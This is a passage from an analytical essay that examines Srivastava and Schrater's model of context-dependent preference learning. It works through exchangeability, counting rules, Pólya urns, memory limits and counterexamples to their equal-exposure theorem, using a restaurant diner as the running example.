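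The two weights also multiply different quantities. Huttegger's weight multiplies counts, so a longer café record has more influence. Ten times as many café orders in the same proportions would raise the steakhouse estimate from 0.36 to 0.64. The desirability score multiplies win frequencies, so a café record of 80 wins in 100 has the same effect as one of 8 in 10 if the context posterior and observation probabilities are held fixed. The model could support real analogy if p(c|o) measured similarity, as the 2015 account of memory recall suggests, but then the weights would no longer be the probabilities of being in each context.

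De Finetti's setup also assumes that the agent knows which context each observation came from, as someone tossing two coins knows which coin produced each result. The diner has to infer the context from menus. If she counts a café visit as a steakhouse visit, her tallies will be wrong even if visits are exchangeable within each kind of place.

### Judging symmetry or requiring it

An older tradition, which Huttegger traces through Bayes, Laplace, Keynes and Carnap's early work, treats symmetry as a requirement of reason. If the diner has no evidence that the order of her visits matters, she must treat them as exchangeable. This view is attractive because it gives someone with no relevant knowledge a definite place to start.

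De Finetti thought exchangeability was a personal judgement about a particular situation, and that making it takes knowledge. Having no idea whether tastes change is different from having reason to think they are steady. On his view, counting is justified only relative to the judgement behind it. If a diner trusts her win frequencies but insists that her latest orders tell her more than her early ones, she is being inconsistent. She can fix this by changing either the counting rule or her judgement.

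De Finetti's position seems stronger for choice histories, because people often know of reasons why order matters. But it creates a problem for Srivastava and Schrater's definition of rationality, which requires the same history to lead to the same preference. Two diners with identical histories can reach different preferences if one thinks her tastes are steady and the other doesn't, or if they start with different α's. The definition works only if these judgements count as part of the agent's history or are fixed in advance.

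### When counting goes wrong

The simplest problem is that tastes can change. Suppose a diner ordered steak on her first five visits and never on her next five. The rule with both α's equal to 1 gives steak a probability of 6/12, the same as if she had ordered it only on the last five. Wakker acknowledges that people can have good reasons for changing their tastes, but his derivation of Carnap's rule assumes that tastes stay the same. An agent could give recent choices more weight or treat this year as a new context, but either way it would give up exchangeability across the whole record.

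The rule also does badly when choices follow a regular pattern. *Pattern Learning* (2017), a chapter on the limits of order-invariant learning, opens with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's objection that Carnap's methods could learn that about nine tenths of the balls are red, but not that every other ball is red. A diner who has alternated between steak and fish for ten visits, ending with fish, will almost certainly have steak next, yet the rule gives steak a probability of 6/12. The remedy is a weaker symmetry called Markov exchangeability, under which the agent counts which choice followed which. The diner chose steak all four times she returned after having fish, so with the same α's the estimate rises to 5/6.

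Satiation can break the rule in two ways. The diner who plans to have each dessert once doesn't care about the order, so counting still works, but having cake makes her less likely to choose it next time. The formula can represent this with negative α's. If both are −1, the probability of cake starts at 1/2 and falls to 0 after she has had it. Wakker's version of the theorem assumes that each observation makes its outcome more likely, but he notes that it needs only minor changes if each observation makes its outcome less likely. More often, someone who had salmon last night wants something else tonight and is ready for salmon again next week. The formula can't represent this with any choice of α's, because it ignores when each choice was made.

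A different problem arises when the person writing the menu knows the diner's tastes. Suppose the diner wants fish on half of all evenings. A friend who cooks for her can usually tell, so he offers salmon on 90 percent of the evenings when she wants fish and 10 percent of the others. If she takes salmon exactly when she wants fish, its win frequency will be 0.9 at his table, compared with 0.5 at a restaurant that always serves salmon. Her visits to the friend may be exchangeable, so checking for drift wouldn't reveal the problem, and she has to recognize his table as a separate context.

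The friend may also respond to her choices. If he takes salmon off the menu whenever she refuses it, anyone who learns that next week's menu has no salmon can infer that she probably refused it tonight. Huttegger excludes such cases by assuming that future contexts carry no information about the next outcome. He warns that this assumption fails for medical treatments when doctors choose the next treatment based on whether the last one worked.

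The agent's own choices become part of the history it learns from, which also breaks exchangeability. Suppose a friend persuades the diner to order salmon on one steakhouse visit, and she otherwise orders whatever she has chosen most often. If he does this on her fifth visit, after four steaks, the sequence is SSSSF, where S is steak and F is salmon. If he does it on her first visit, she has a reason to order salmon again, so FSSSS is much less likely than SSSSF, even though the counts are the same.

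### What the two papers assume

Srivastava and Schrater list three assumptions about memory in the 2015 paper, covering which options were acceptable, which were available and which contexts the agent recalls. They don't list exchangeability, although the agent relies on it when turning repeated decisions in a context into a single proportion. Both papers do state a symmetry condition, equal exposure, but it concerns how often options appear without each other and doesn't restrict the order of occasions. Costa (2025) notes that exchangeability already played a foundational role in psychological models of how people learn categories.

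The 2015 paper acknowledges that its framework leaves out temporal factors such as the discounting of future rewards. It also claims to predict effects of the order in which people see options, citing studies where the price people would pay for cups of ice cream depended on which cup they saw first. Both claims can be true, but the model allows only limited order effects. Someone who prices the first cup before seeing the second has a shorter record, so the order can affect that price. Once two people have the same complete record, the model gives them the same scores regardless of the order in which it built up, so order can have a lasting effect only by changing which choices go into the record.

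Making the assumption explicit would also solve a problem that Srivastava and Schrater raise about their own account. They worry that someone choosing a route to work for the 2,000th time would have to consult 1,999 memories, so familiar choices would take the most effort. If the occasions within each context are exchangeable, the agent only needs to keep count of how often each option appeared in that context and how often it won. But if people recall only some of their experiences, as Srivastava and Schrater suggest, and recent ones come to mind more easily, the order of those experiences matters again.

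### Options nobody has met before

The Johnson–Carnap rule needs a complete list of outcomes at the start, because Σα includes an α for each of them. A diner who has never heard of frog legs can't give them an α, but she can give a probability to ordering something she has never had before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) studies beliefs of this kind, which identify objects by when they first occurred instead of by name.

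Suppose the diner orders one dish on two of three visits and a different dish on the other. She could order the repeated dish on the first and second visits, the first and third, or the second and third. Each case divides the visits into a group of two and a group of one. Under partition exchangeability, divisions with the same group sizes have the same probability, whatever the dishes are.

Further conditions like Johnson's lead to a rule with two parameters, θ and d. After T orders of k different dishes, the probability of a new dish is (dk + θ) / (T + θ), and the probability of a dish she has ordered n times is (n − d) / (T + θ). A higher θ makes her more likely to order new dishes early on, and with a higher d, each new dish she tries raises the probability of another by more. Setting d to 0 and θ to 1 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838. *On Johnson's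 "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews the conditions behind rules of this type, which statisticians use to predict the discovery of new species.

Suppose she has ordered steak five times, salmon three times, and chicken and pasta once each. With θ at 1 and d at 0.5, the probability that her next order is a new dish is 3/11, compared with 4.5/11 for steak and 2.5/11 for salmon. If the menu has two dishes she has never tried, the rule can't divide the 3/11 between them, because that would take some knowledge of what the dishes are like.

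Under this rule, trying frog legs would lower her probabilities for steak and salmon by the same proportion, so the odds between them would stay at 9 to 5. A rule for new options within a single context therefore can't produce the frog-legs reversal. In 2012, Srivastava and Schrater pointed to hierarchical Dirichlet processes as a way to handle new options. In these models, contexts can share a growing list of categories while each keeps its own frequencies.

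## How the estimates respond to new evidence

Each new decision can change the diner's desirability scores in two ways. Her order adds a win for the dish she chose and a loss for the others on the menu to her record in that context. The menu is evidence about what type of place she is in, so it changes how much weight each context gets, even if she leaves without ordering. Each additional order matters less as the record grows, but a new menu can shift the odds between two contexts by the same factor whether it is her first or her hundredth.

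### Why the steps shrink

Suppose she has ordered salmon on 7 of the 10 occasions when a context offered it. If she started with a uniform prior, under which every win rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, both α's in the counting rule are 1 and her estimate is 8/12, or 0.667. Another salmon order raises it to 9/13, or 0.692. If she had ordered salmon on 70 of 100 occasions, another salmon order would raise her estimate only from 0.696 to 0.699.

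The counting rule, which Huttegger derives from exchangeability and Johnson's condition, is equivalent to correcting the old estimate a little each time:

new estimate = old estimate + (outcome − old estimate) / (n + Σα + 1)

The outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and n is the number of earlier occasions. The estimate changes more when the outcome is more surprising. After 7 wins in 10, a loss lowers the estimate from 2/3 to 8/13 (about 0.615), twice as much as a win would raise it. She also thinks a win is twice as likely as a loss, so the change she expects on average is zero. If she expected the next outcome to raise her estimate on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

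When a win frequency changes, the score changes by that amount multiplied by the weight of the context. When the diner thought she was probably in a steakhouse, salmon scored 0.267, with a weight of eight ninths on steakhouses and one ninth on cafés. If everything else stayed the same, one more salmon order in a steakhouse would change salmon's win frequency there from 1/5 to 2/6 and raise the score to 0.385. One more in a café would change the win frequency there from 8/10 to 9/11 and raise the score to 0.269.

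Steps shrink like this only if the agent counts. In 2012, Srivastava and Schrater also gave an update that multiplies the agent's belief that each option is best in a context by the probability of the latest information about desirability. If that probability is 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest, a single salmon order eliminates steak, and a later steak order eliminates salmon too, leaving the agent with nothing to choose. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, three salmon orders would take the diner from an even belief to 0.93 for salmon. Multiplying makes sense if one dish is always the best and the diner only has to find out which, but it can't represent a diner who wants salmon 70 percent of the time. In 2015, Srivastava and Schrater replaced the product with a sum over remembered decisions, which is much closer to counting.

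### Does the first preference come back?

In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater predicted that the diner would return to salmon with the short menu and switch again each time the frog legs came back. They didn't work through a series of menus, but their 2012 updating rule makes this possible, because the belief about the context after one menu becomes the prior for the next.

When four dishes exist, each three-dish menu multiplies the odds that the restaurant is cheap by 3/4, and each two-dish menu multiplies them by 4/3. If the diner starts with even odds and sees k three-dish menus followed by one two-dish menu, the odds become 0.75^(k−1). In the table, his desirability probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3, so only his belief about the restaurant changes.

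| Three-dish menus before the two-dish menu | Probability of a cheap restaurant | Salmon | Steak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.471 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 0.360 | 0.444 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.396 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.070 | 0.328 | 0.672 |

After the diner sees frog legs on the menu once, salmon and steak are tied. After he sees them two or more times, he still orders steak when the menu goes back to two dishes. After five three-dish menus, he would have to see six two-dish menus before salmon ranked above steak again.

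The diner in the story sees the short menu first, which is slight evidence that the restaurant is cheap. If his prior probability that it is cheap is between 3/7 and 1/2, he orders salmon, then steak when frog legs appear on the menu, then salmon again when they are gone. He would keep switching for as long as the two menus alternated, because each exactly cancels the evidence from the other. But if he saw the three-dish menu twice in a row, he would still order steak the next time he saw the short one.

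A more realistic menu likelihood makes the predicted return to salmon harder. With the earlier figures for how often each type of place serves frog legs, a long menu, which includes them, divides the odds of a cheap restaurant by eight, while a short menu, which doesn't, multiplies those odds by only about 1.6. Starting from even odds, he would need five short menus to undo the effect of one long menu. Under the overlap rule from 2015, a long menu multiplies the odds of a cheap restaurant by 2/3 and a short one leaves them unchanged, so no number of short menus would bring him back to salmon.

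Staying with steak can be reasonable if he goes back to the same restaurant, because he already knows that its kitchen can cook frog legs, even on a night when they are off the menu. If he goes to a different restaurant, last week's frog legs are poor evidence about tonight's chef. The updating rule suits the first case because it treats all the menus as evidence about one unchanging context, while the prediction suits the second.

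This makes the prediction a weaker test than it seems. Srivastava and Schrater use it to separate their model from the rival account, which predicts that he stays with steak, but their own updating rule can also lead him to stay with steak. If he did so in an experiment, we couldn't tell which account was right unless the experimenter had made it clear to him that the restaurant had changed.

The prediction holds if the context can change between decisions. The 2012 notation gives each decision its own context, but the updating rule has no step for moving between contexts. Suppose there is a fixed probability, before each new menu, that the diner has moved to the other type of restaurant. Between menus, his belief then drifts back towards even odds. If that probability is above about 0.245, he orders salmon from the first short menu he sees, however many long ones came before it. If it is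 0.1, salmon scores only 0.456 after five long menus, and he orders steak.

Counting only exact matches, as the published example does for the short menu, wouldn't help. The long menu would reduce the probability of a cheap restaurant to zero, and the next short menu would do the same for an upscale one, so the diner would have to start each evening with a fresh prior.

That prior could come from how common each type of restaurant is, which fits Srivastava and Schrater's remark that people should remember frequently encountered contexts more easily. Suppose he can tell by the end of each meal which type of restaurant he was in, and has visited fifty of each. After five more upscale restaurants, his prior for a cheap one is 50/105, or 0.476, and salmon scores 0.519 on a short menu. He would still go back to salmon after sixteen upscale restaurants in a row. He is now learning how often he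 visits each type of restaurant, so his belief changes in the same small steps as a win frequency.

### Learning from one's own orders

Suppose a restaurant always offers salmon and steak, and a diner with no record of past choices picks salmon at random on her first visit. With every α at 1, salmon now scores 2/3 and steak 1/3. Srivastava and Schrater's agent always takes the option with the highest score, so her random first pick leads her to order salmon on every later visit. After ten visits, the scores are 11/12 and 1/12.

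Ordering steak one evening wouldn't change this. Steak would then have one win in eleven appearances and a score of 2/13, so she would go back to salmon the next time. If every order counts as a win, it also makes no difference whether she enjoys the salmon. The 2015 idea of recording what was acceptable could prevent this. If she marked a bad first salmon as a loss, its score would fall to 1/3. Steak would move ahead at 1/2, provided that she hadn't also given it a loss for not being chosen that evening.

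Srivastava and Schrater also describe the model's outputs as choice probabilities, which suggests a less rigid agent that chooses each dish with probability proportional to its count. If she starts with one imagined order of each dish, she has an even chance of ordering salmon on her first visit. Ordering it raises the chance to 2/3, and ordering it again raises it to 3/4. This process is known as Pólya's urn, and it gives the same predictions as the counting rule.

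*A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains that the share of each colour eventually settles at a random level. With one ball of each colour at the start, every level from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the diner could end up ordering salmon almost always, almost never or half the time. After ten visits, ten salmon orders are as likely as five, each with probability 1/11.

The more imagined orders she starts with, the less her first real order affects later ones. If she starts with ten of each dish instead of one, her long-run share of salmon has about a 95 percent chance of falling between 0.29 and 0.71, and ordering salmon on her first visit raises the chance that she orders it on her second only from 0.5 to 0.524. Early orders also matter more than late ones, because they influence everything that follows. If she starts with one imagined order of each dish, choosing salmon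 instead of steak on her first visit raises her expected long-run share of salmon from 1/3 to 2/3. On her hundredth visit, the same choice raises it by only 1/102.

### Why the urn is still exchangeable

Every order in this process affects the next, so it may seem that the sequence has to matter. But suppose the diner orders salmon (F, for fish) twice and steak (S) once. The probabilities of the three possible sequences are

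FFS: 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12

FSF: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

SFF: 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12

The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4 because the urn gains one ball with each visit. The first salmon order contributes a numerator of 1 and the second a numerator of 2, wherever they occur, and steak's numerators work the same way. Reordering the visits only rearranges the numbers being multiplied, so their product stays the same. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the same reason for calling the draws exchangeable.

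By de Finetti's theorem, the urn must therefore be equivalent to a fixed rate that the diner doesn't know. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) matches the starting number of balls of each colour to the parameters of a Beta prior over that rate, with one ball of each colour corresponding to a uniform prior. *Characterization of exchangeable measure-valued Pólya urn sequences* (2023) adds the converse, that any exchangeable series of two outcomes with a Beta prior follows the urn's rule.

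This limits what we can learn from a choice history. Suppose one diner starts with no preference for either dish and acquires one through her own orders, as in the urn. Another has had a fixed rate of ordering salmon since birth, and that rate was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two have the same probability of producing any given sequence of orders, so someone who saw only their orders could never tell them apart, however many visits the record covered.

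An experimenter could distinguish groups of such diners by controlling their first order. Suppose a friend orders salmon for every diner on the first visit. Those who learn from their own order history then have a 2/3 chance of ordering it on the second. Those with fixed rates aren't affected, and on average half of them order it. This is a good reason to prefer experiments that assign people a history over records of what they happened to choose.

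The share of salmon in the urn can settle anywhere because it doesn't drift. When the chance of salmon is 2/3, it rises to 3/4 if she orders salmon and falls to 1/2 if she doesn't, so on average it stays at 2/3. A small change to the rule can cause drift. If she misses whatever she didn't order, and so adds half an imagined order for it each time, her share of salmon drifts towards one half. An agent that always picks the top score drifts the other way, towards having only one dish. *Vertex-reinfoced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* treats whether there is drift as decisive for the long-run outcome. It also reports that Arthur and colleagues used urns with and without drift in the 1980s to explain patterns of market share, where an early lead can have similar effects.

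### Options without a record

A dish the diner has never seen raises a different problem, because she has no wins or losses to update. Having no evidence about a dish is different from having evidence that she doesn't want it. Srivastava and Schrater claim that their model handles missing comparisons because it "simply sets the corresponding evidence to zero." But if a new dish scores zero, an agent that always picks the top score will never order it while anything else on the menu scores higher, so the dish will never get a win.

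A uniform prior would start the new dish at 1/2. In a steakhouse where the diner has chosen steak four times out of five, steak scores 5/7, or 0.71, so she orders steak again. The new dish has now been passed over once, and its score falls to 1/3. After ten such evenings it is down to 1/12, although she has never tasted it. In standard reinforcement learning, an option can keep its starting value until the agent tries it, but here the value falls each time the agent picks something else. A new dish therefore has its best chance on the first night, and whether she tries it then depends largely on its starting value.

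Discovering a dish can also change a diner's beliefs about restaurants that don't serve it. Learning of a fifth dish, such as lobster, would reduce the 2012 mismatch penalty from 1/4 to 1/5. For the frog-legs diner with even prior odds, the probability that the restaurant is cheap after seeing the three-dish menu would then rise from 3/7 to 4/9. It is hard to see why learning that lobster exists should make the diner less sure that a restaurant serving frog legs is good.

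### Remembering only some of the past

Srivastava and Schrater concede that recalling every past case is unrealistic, citing research on habituation and response times. If people recall only some of their experiences, the number they recall strongly affects their choices. Suppose 70 percent of the diner's orders in a long record were salmon and the rest were steak. If she recalls the whole record and picks the dish with more wins, she always orders salmon. If she recalls one past order at random and repeats it, she orders salmon 70 percent of the time, which is the rule for Pólya's urn. If she recalls five at random and follows the majority, she orders salmon about 84 percent of the time. Salmon's share of her record would then tend to grow, because she orders it more often than 70 percent of the time. A diner who always orders salmon and one who follows the urn rule can therefore have the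 same memories and compare dishes in the same way, and differ only in how much they recall.

If she forgets all but her last ten orders, and adds one imagined order of each dish, her chance of ordering steak never falls below 1/12. She may order salmon for months, but eventually a few steak orders will come close together and her habit can change. Her share of salmon therefore never settles permanently, unlike the share in the urn.

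She could also forget gradually, by moving her estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome. Suppose the fraction is 0.2 and her estimate for steak starts at 0.5. Five steak orders followed by five salmon orders would leave it at 0.27, while the reverse order would leave it at 0.73. The counting rule gives 0.5 either way. Gradual forgetting is better if her tastes are changing, but worse if they are steady, because she discards useful evidence and her estimate never settles.

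In his dissertation, Srivastava proposes that people try to learn what to do as efficiently as they can, but base their decisions on what spares them from remembering past experiences, and that this limits their learning in systematic ways. This principle goes well beyond the formula for the desirability score, which has no penalty for recalling a context.

Limited memory might restore the prediction that the diner goes back to salmon when the short menu returns. A diner who remembers the evidence from five three-dish menus orders steak when the frog legs disappear. If he has forgotten those menus and starts again with even odds, salmon scores 0.529 on the short menu, and he orders it as he did the first time.

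## When the score agrees with a stable order of preference

People rank many things the same way in every setting, unlike the frog-legs diner, whose ranking of salmon and steak depends on the menu. If a diner prefers salmon to steak on every menu that has both, a model that learns from her choices should learn that ranking. In 2012 Srivastava and Schrater claimed to have proved that their model does, provided her history meets three conditions. They wanted this result because an agent that remembers only which option won each time might otherwise fail to make the orderly choices that a utility function guarantees.

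### The three conditions

A score represents a preference order if, for any two options x and y, R(x) is greater than R(y) exactly when the agent prefers x to y. The conditions are:

- **Context consistency.** An agent that prefers x to y in one context prefers x to y in every context that contains both. The frog-legs diner violates this.
- **Transitivity between contexts.** If the agent prefers salmon to steak in cafés and steak to chicken in steakhouses, it prefers salmon to chicken everywhere.
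- **Equal exposure.** For any two options, as many contexts contain only the first as contain only the second.

Context consistency and transitivity describe a stable ranking. Srivastava and Schrater treat context consistency as the counterpart of completeness, but it doesn't apply to two dishes that never share a context. The agent may have no preference between such dishes, but the score can still rank one above the other.

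Equal exposure depends on which options the agent was offered. It holds for every pair exactly when every option appears in the same number of contexts. For any pair x and y, the contexts containing x are those with both options plus those with x but not y, and likewise for y. The contexts with both add equally to each total, so the totals match exactly when as many contexts contain x without y as y without x.

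The 2012 version requires this equality only in the limit of infinitely many decisions. Srivastava and Schrater concede this is a strict requirement, but argue that any method of inferring preferences from experience needs infinite data to match a utility function. In 2015 they dropped the limit and applied the condition to the existing history.

Taken literally, the limit is a weak condition. If salmon appears without steak on every tenth menu, and steak without salmon on every hundredth, both counts still grow to infinity. If we count different menus and ignore repeats, the two numbers become equal once every possible menu has come up, however rare some are. But the proof requires the two kinds of menu to make up equal shares of the record.

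Srivastava and Schrater also point out that their theorem doesn't need continuity, a technical axiom that they say ordinal utility requires. This isn't much of an advantage, because ordinal utility doesn't need it either when the number of options is finite. Lecture notes from Columbia University prove by induction that every complete and transitive ranking of a finite set can be represented by a utility function. Srivastava and Schrater's theorem would add that the agent can calculate such a function from its choice history.

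### How the proof goes

Srivastava sets out the proof in his dissertation. Suppose the agent prefers x to y. He sorts the contexts by whether they contain both options, only x, only y, or neither, and the last group drops out. He also takes the observation probability to be 1 in every context that contains an option and 0 elsewhere. The score for x is then

R(x) = (k_x P_x + k_xy P_xy) / (P_x + P_xy)

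Here P_x is the total probability of the contexts with x but not y, and P_xy is that of the contexts with both. The k's measure how often x wins in each group. They must be proportions for the score to stay between 0 and 1, although Srivastava describes them as counts. The score for y has the same form, with k_y, P_y and k_yx.

If equal exposure makes P_x equal to P_y, the denominators are the same and only the numerators matter. In contexts with both options, y never wins, because the agent prefers x. Srivastava argues that x wins at least as often as y in the other contexts, since by transitivity x beats everything y beats. The numerator for x is therefore at least as large, and it is strictly larger if x wins at least once when both are present.

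The argument about the contexts where x and y appear separately works only if they face the same rivals there. If x faces stronger rivals than y does, it can lose more often even though it would beat everything that y beats. Srivastava says that with infinite data both options will meet "the same alternative possibilities", and he describes equal exposure as capturing the idea that menus are random subsets of the options. Random menus would justify the step, but they are a much stronger assumption than equal exposure, and neither paper lists them among the conditions. The dissertation infers that the rivals match from the fact that every option appears equally often, but that doesn't follow.

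### Equal exposure to unequal rivals

The problem arises, for example, in a small record of choices by an agent who ranks four options in the order a, b, c, d and always chooses the highest-ranked one on the menu.

| Menu | Times offered | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | a |
| b, c | 1 | b |
| c, d | 3 | c |
| a, d | 1 | a |

Every option appears four times, and every choice fits the ranking. The win frequencies are 4/4 for a, 1/4 for b, 3/4 for c and 0/4 for d. The score therefore puts c far above b, although the agent chose b the one time it was offered both. This happens because three of b's four appearances were against a, the best option, while three of c's were against d, the worst.

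We computed these figures by treating each decision as a separate memory, as in the 2015 formula for a decision history. We could instead treat the four different menus as four contexts. Each option then appears in two contexts, so exposure is still equal. Weighting the contexts by how often they occurred gives the same scores as before, and weighting them equally gives b and c a score of 1/2 each, which is still wrong.

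More data in the same proportions doesn't help. After eight million such menus, each option would have appeared on exactly half of them and the scores would be unchanged. Infinite data rules out this record only if the menus are random, because then the missing pairs, a with c and b with d, would also come up. Adding each missing pair once isn't enough, since b would score 2/5 and c would score 3/5.

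The context posterior gives more weight to memories that resemble the present menu, but this can be too weak to correct the ranking. Suppose the agent is offered b and c again. With four options in existence, the 2012 mismatch penalty gives this menu a likelihood of 1 in the context {b, c}, 1/2 in {a, b} and {c, d}, and 0 in {a, d}. Multiplying by how often each context occurred gives weights in the ratio 2:3:3:0. The scores are 2/5 for b and 3/5 for c, so the agent takes c. The 2015 overlap rule produces the same weights and the same mistake. The agent would take b only if its one memory of exactly this menu outweighed all three memories of choosing c over d.

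Equalizing exposure can make things worse. Without the menu {a, d} and two of the three {c, d} menus, exposure is unequal and c scores 1/2. Adding those three menus back equalizes exposure but also gives c two more easy wins, which raises its score to 3/4.

This problem is familiar in the design of sports tournaments. *On the ranking of a Swiss system chess team tournament* (2015) calls a set of comparisons balanced if every competitor has the same number of them, and round-robin if every pair meets exactly once. If we treat menus of two as matches, equal exposure makes a record balanced, so the record above is balanced, but it isn't a round robin. As *Tournament design* (2024) explains, any two players in a round robin face the same opponents apart from each other, so a ranking can usually ignore how strong those opponents were. When the COVID-19 pandemic stopped many leagues partway through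 a season, adding up points no longer gave a fair table, because some teams had faced much harder opponents than others. *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons* (2016) raises the same objection to ranking by total points in Swiss-system tournaments, where not all players meet and those with weaker opponents can collect points more easily.

The record contains enough information to recover the true order. The Columbia University notes define preference by what an agent chooses from menus of two. By this definition the agent prefers a to b, b to c and c to d, and transitivity implies the rest of the order. The win frequency loses this information because it includes b's three losses but not what b lost to. Methods that correct for the strength of rivals have to record both the losses and the rivals involved.

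Srivastava and Schrater suggest that their conditions could also measure how far people are from economic rationality. They would measure departure from consistency as n/N, where n is the number of violations in a history of N choices, and departure from transitivity in the same way. When there are few violations, they expect behaviour to approach that of an agent with a stable ranking. The record above contains no violations, and an agent that used the score would still choose c over b.

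### Leading in every context and losing overall

The proof also relies on setting the observation probability to 1 for every option that a context contains. In the 2015 model, this probability is how often the option appears there, which can differ a great deal between options. Suppose an agent has seen 200 menus in each of two contexts, with these results:

| | First context | Second context | Both together |
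|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 wins in 10 (90%) | 30 wins in 100 (30%) | 39 wins in 110 (35%) |
| y | 80 wins in 100 (80%) | 2 wins in 10 (20%) | 82 wins in 110 (75%) |

In each context x has the higher win frequency, but overall y is far ahead. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It arises here because y appeared mostly in the first context, where winning is easy, while x appeared mostly in the second, where winning is hard. A single fixed ranking with x above y could produce all of these figures if the second context had stronger rivals.

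Equal exposure doesn't prevent this. Both options appear in both contexts, and each appears on 110 menus, so their exposure is equal whether we count contexts or menus.

If the agent thinks the two contexts are equally likely, the desirability score reproduces the pooled figures, 0.35 for x and 0.75 for y. The observation probabilities are 0.05 for x and 0.5 for y in the first context, and these are swapped in the second, so the formula gives more weight to each option's record in the context where that option was common. The context posterior corrects this, so that x scores higher, only if the agent gives one of the contexts a probability above about 98 percent.

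With the observation probabilities set to 1, as in the proof, both options get the same weights and x leads by 0.6 to 0.5. The theorem therefore covers only a special case of the 2015 formula. Dropping the observation probability from the formula and averaging over the contexts where both options have a record would also give them the same weights. This is another reason, besides the double counting, to doubt whether the observation probability belongs in the formula.

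### Options that have met the same rivals

A stronger condition does make the ranking correct. Two options x and y are interchangeable if they have appeared equally often with each set of rivals. For example, if x has appeared five times with just lobster and chicken, so has y. Swapping the names of x and y would then leave the list of menus unchanged. This is a symmetry between options, unlike exchangeability, which concerns occasions.

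Suppose x and y are interchangeable, and the agent always chooses the best option on the menu according to a fixed ranking without ties. If x ranks above y, then x's win frequency is at least as high as y's.

The proof begins with the menus that contain both options, from which the agent never chooses y because x is available. Interchangeability guarantees that the menus containing y but not x can be matched one-to-one with menus on which x faced the same rivals. Whenever y won, it ranked above all its rivals. Since x ranks above y, x also ranks above those rivals, so it won the matching menu. So x has at least as many wins as y, and because the two options have appeared equally often, its win frequency is at least as high.

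The score of x is strictly higher than that of y if x won at least one menu that also contained y. It is also strictly higher if x and y separately faced the same set of rivals and the best of those rivals ranks between them, so that x won and y lost. If neither happened, the two scores are equal. This is the case when every menu included a third option better than both.

In the four-option record, b and c aren't interchangeable, because b met a alone three times and c never did.

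For the full desirability score to agree with the order of preference, the options have to be interchangeable within each context. In each context, they then have the same observation probability, and x's win frequency is at least as high as y's. x's and y's scores are averages with the same weights, so x scores at least as high whatever the agent believes about which context it is in. x's score is strictly higher if its win frequency is strictly higher in some context where the options have appeared and to which the agent gives a positive probability. Simpson's paradox can't occur, because neither option can be more common than the other in the easier context.

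Interchangeability across the whole record isn't enough to make the score agree with the ranking. Suppose the ranking, from best to worst, is s, x, y, w. The agent has chosen once from {s, x} and once from {y, w} in cafés, and once from {x, w} and once from {s, y} in steakhouses. Over the whole record, x and y have been offered against the same alternatives, and each has been chosen half the time. But an agent that knows it is in a café will give x a score of 0 and y a score of 1, although x ranks above y.

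If every pair of options is interchangeable, then all menus of the same size must have come up equally often, because a series of swaps can turn any menu into any other of that size. A round robin meets this condition for menus of two. With four options it takes only six menus, and the scores are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, in the correct order. This contradicts Srivastava and Schrater's claim that learning from experience always needs infinite data to match a utility function. A short record can be enough when there are finitely many options and the agent never makes a mistake.

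Economists use large-sample results to study harder versions of the problem. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) gives conditions under which estimated preferences converge to a single true preference as the number of observed choices between two options grows, even though each choice reveals at most one selected option. Its applications include consumption bundles and expected utility theory, where there can be infinitely many options.

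Random menus would repair the published proof because they also make options interchangeable in the long run. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses a method of this kind, which ranks items by how many randomly chosen comparisons they win. But this can require a very large number of menus. If a hundred dishes come up in random pairs, two neighbours in the ranking differ in their expected win frequency by only 1/99. Separating two neighbours near the middle by two standard errors requires each to appear about 20,000 times, which means about a million menus in total, compared with 4,950 for a complete round robin of the same dishes.

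### When everything is always on the menu

In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater claimed that equal exposure holds naturally in two settings. Microeconomic models usually treat all options as always available, and laboratory experiments usually show participants every item equally often unless the researchers are studying the effects of context or experience. They concluded that rational choice models may be best suited to these two settings, where critics most often attack them.

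If every menu contains every option, exposure is equal and all pairs are interchangeable. But the agent learns very little if it records only one winner each time. The table gives the scores for options ranked a, b, c, d under several ways of offering them.

| Menus, each offered equally often | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Every set of three | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
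| All four options every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every menu with two or more options | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0 |

The bottom option on any menu can't win, and larger menus leave more options without a win. If all menus have m options, the m − 1 lowest-ranked options never win, so they all score zero. If every menu contains every option, the score separates only the top option from the rest.

So the theorem fails in the first setting that Srivastava and Schrater offer as a natural example of it. The agent prefers b to c, but their scores are equal. The proof goes wrong at its last step, where Srivastava assumes that if the agent prefers x to y, then x must have won at least once when both were present. With a always on the menu, b never wins. The agent still chooses correctly while a is available, but on the first night that the kitchen runs out of a, the other three dishes are tied at zero and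 the score gives the agent no reason to choose b.

The 2015 idea of recording acceptable options could solve this if the agent had that information for every dish. If the agent found better dishes acceptable more often, even records from a full menu would gradually reveal the whole order. The four-option record would also stop being misleading if b were no less acceptable when a is on the menu. Occasional mistakes could help too, if the agent sometimes picked b over a and picked c less often than b. The proof assumes that y never wins when x is present, which rules out such mistakes.

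"Available at all times" can also mean either that every good exists and the consumer has a preference about each one, or that she can take any of them at every decision. The revealed-preference proof in the Columbia University notes depends on smaller menus. It uses a choice from a large menu to establish what the agent would choose from two of its options, then uses those pairs to define the ranking. An economist who saw only choices from one full menu would learn the agent's favourite but not the order of the rest.

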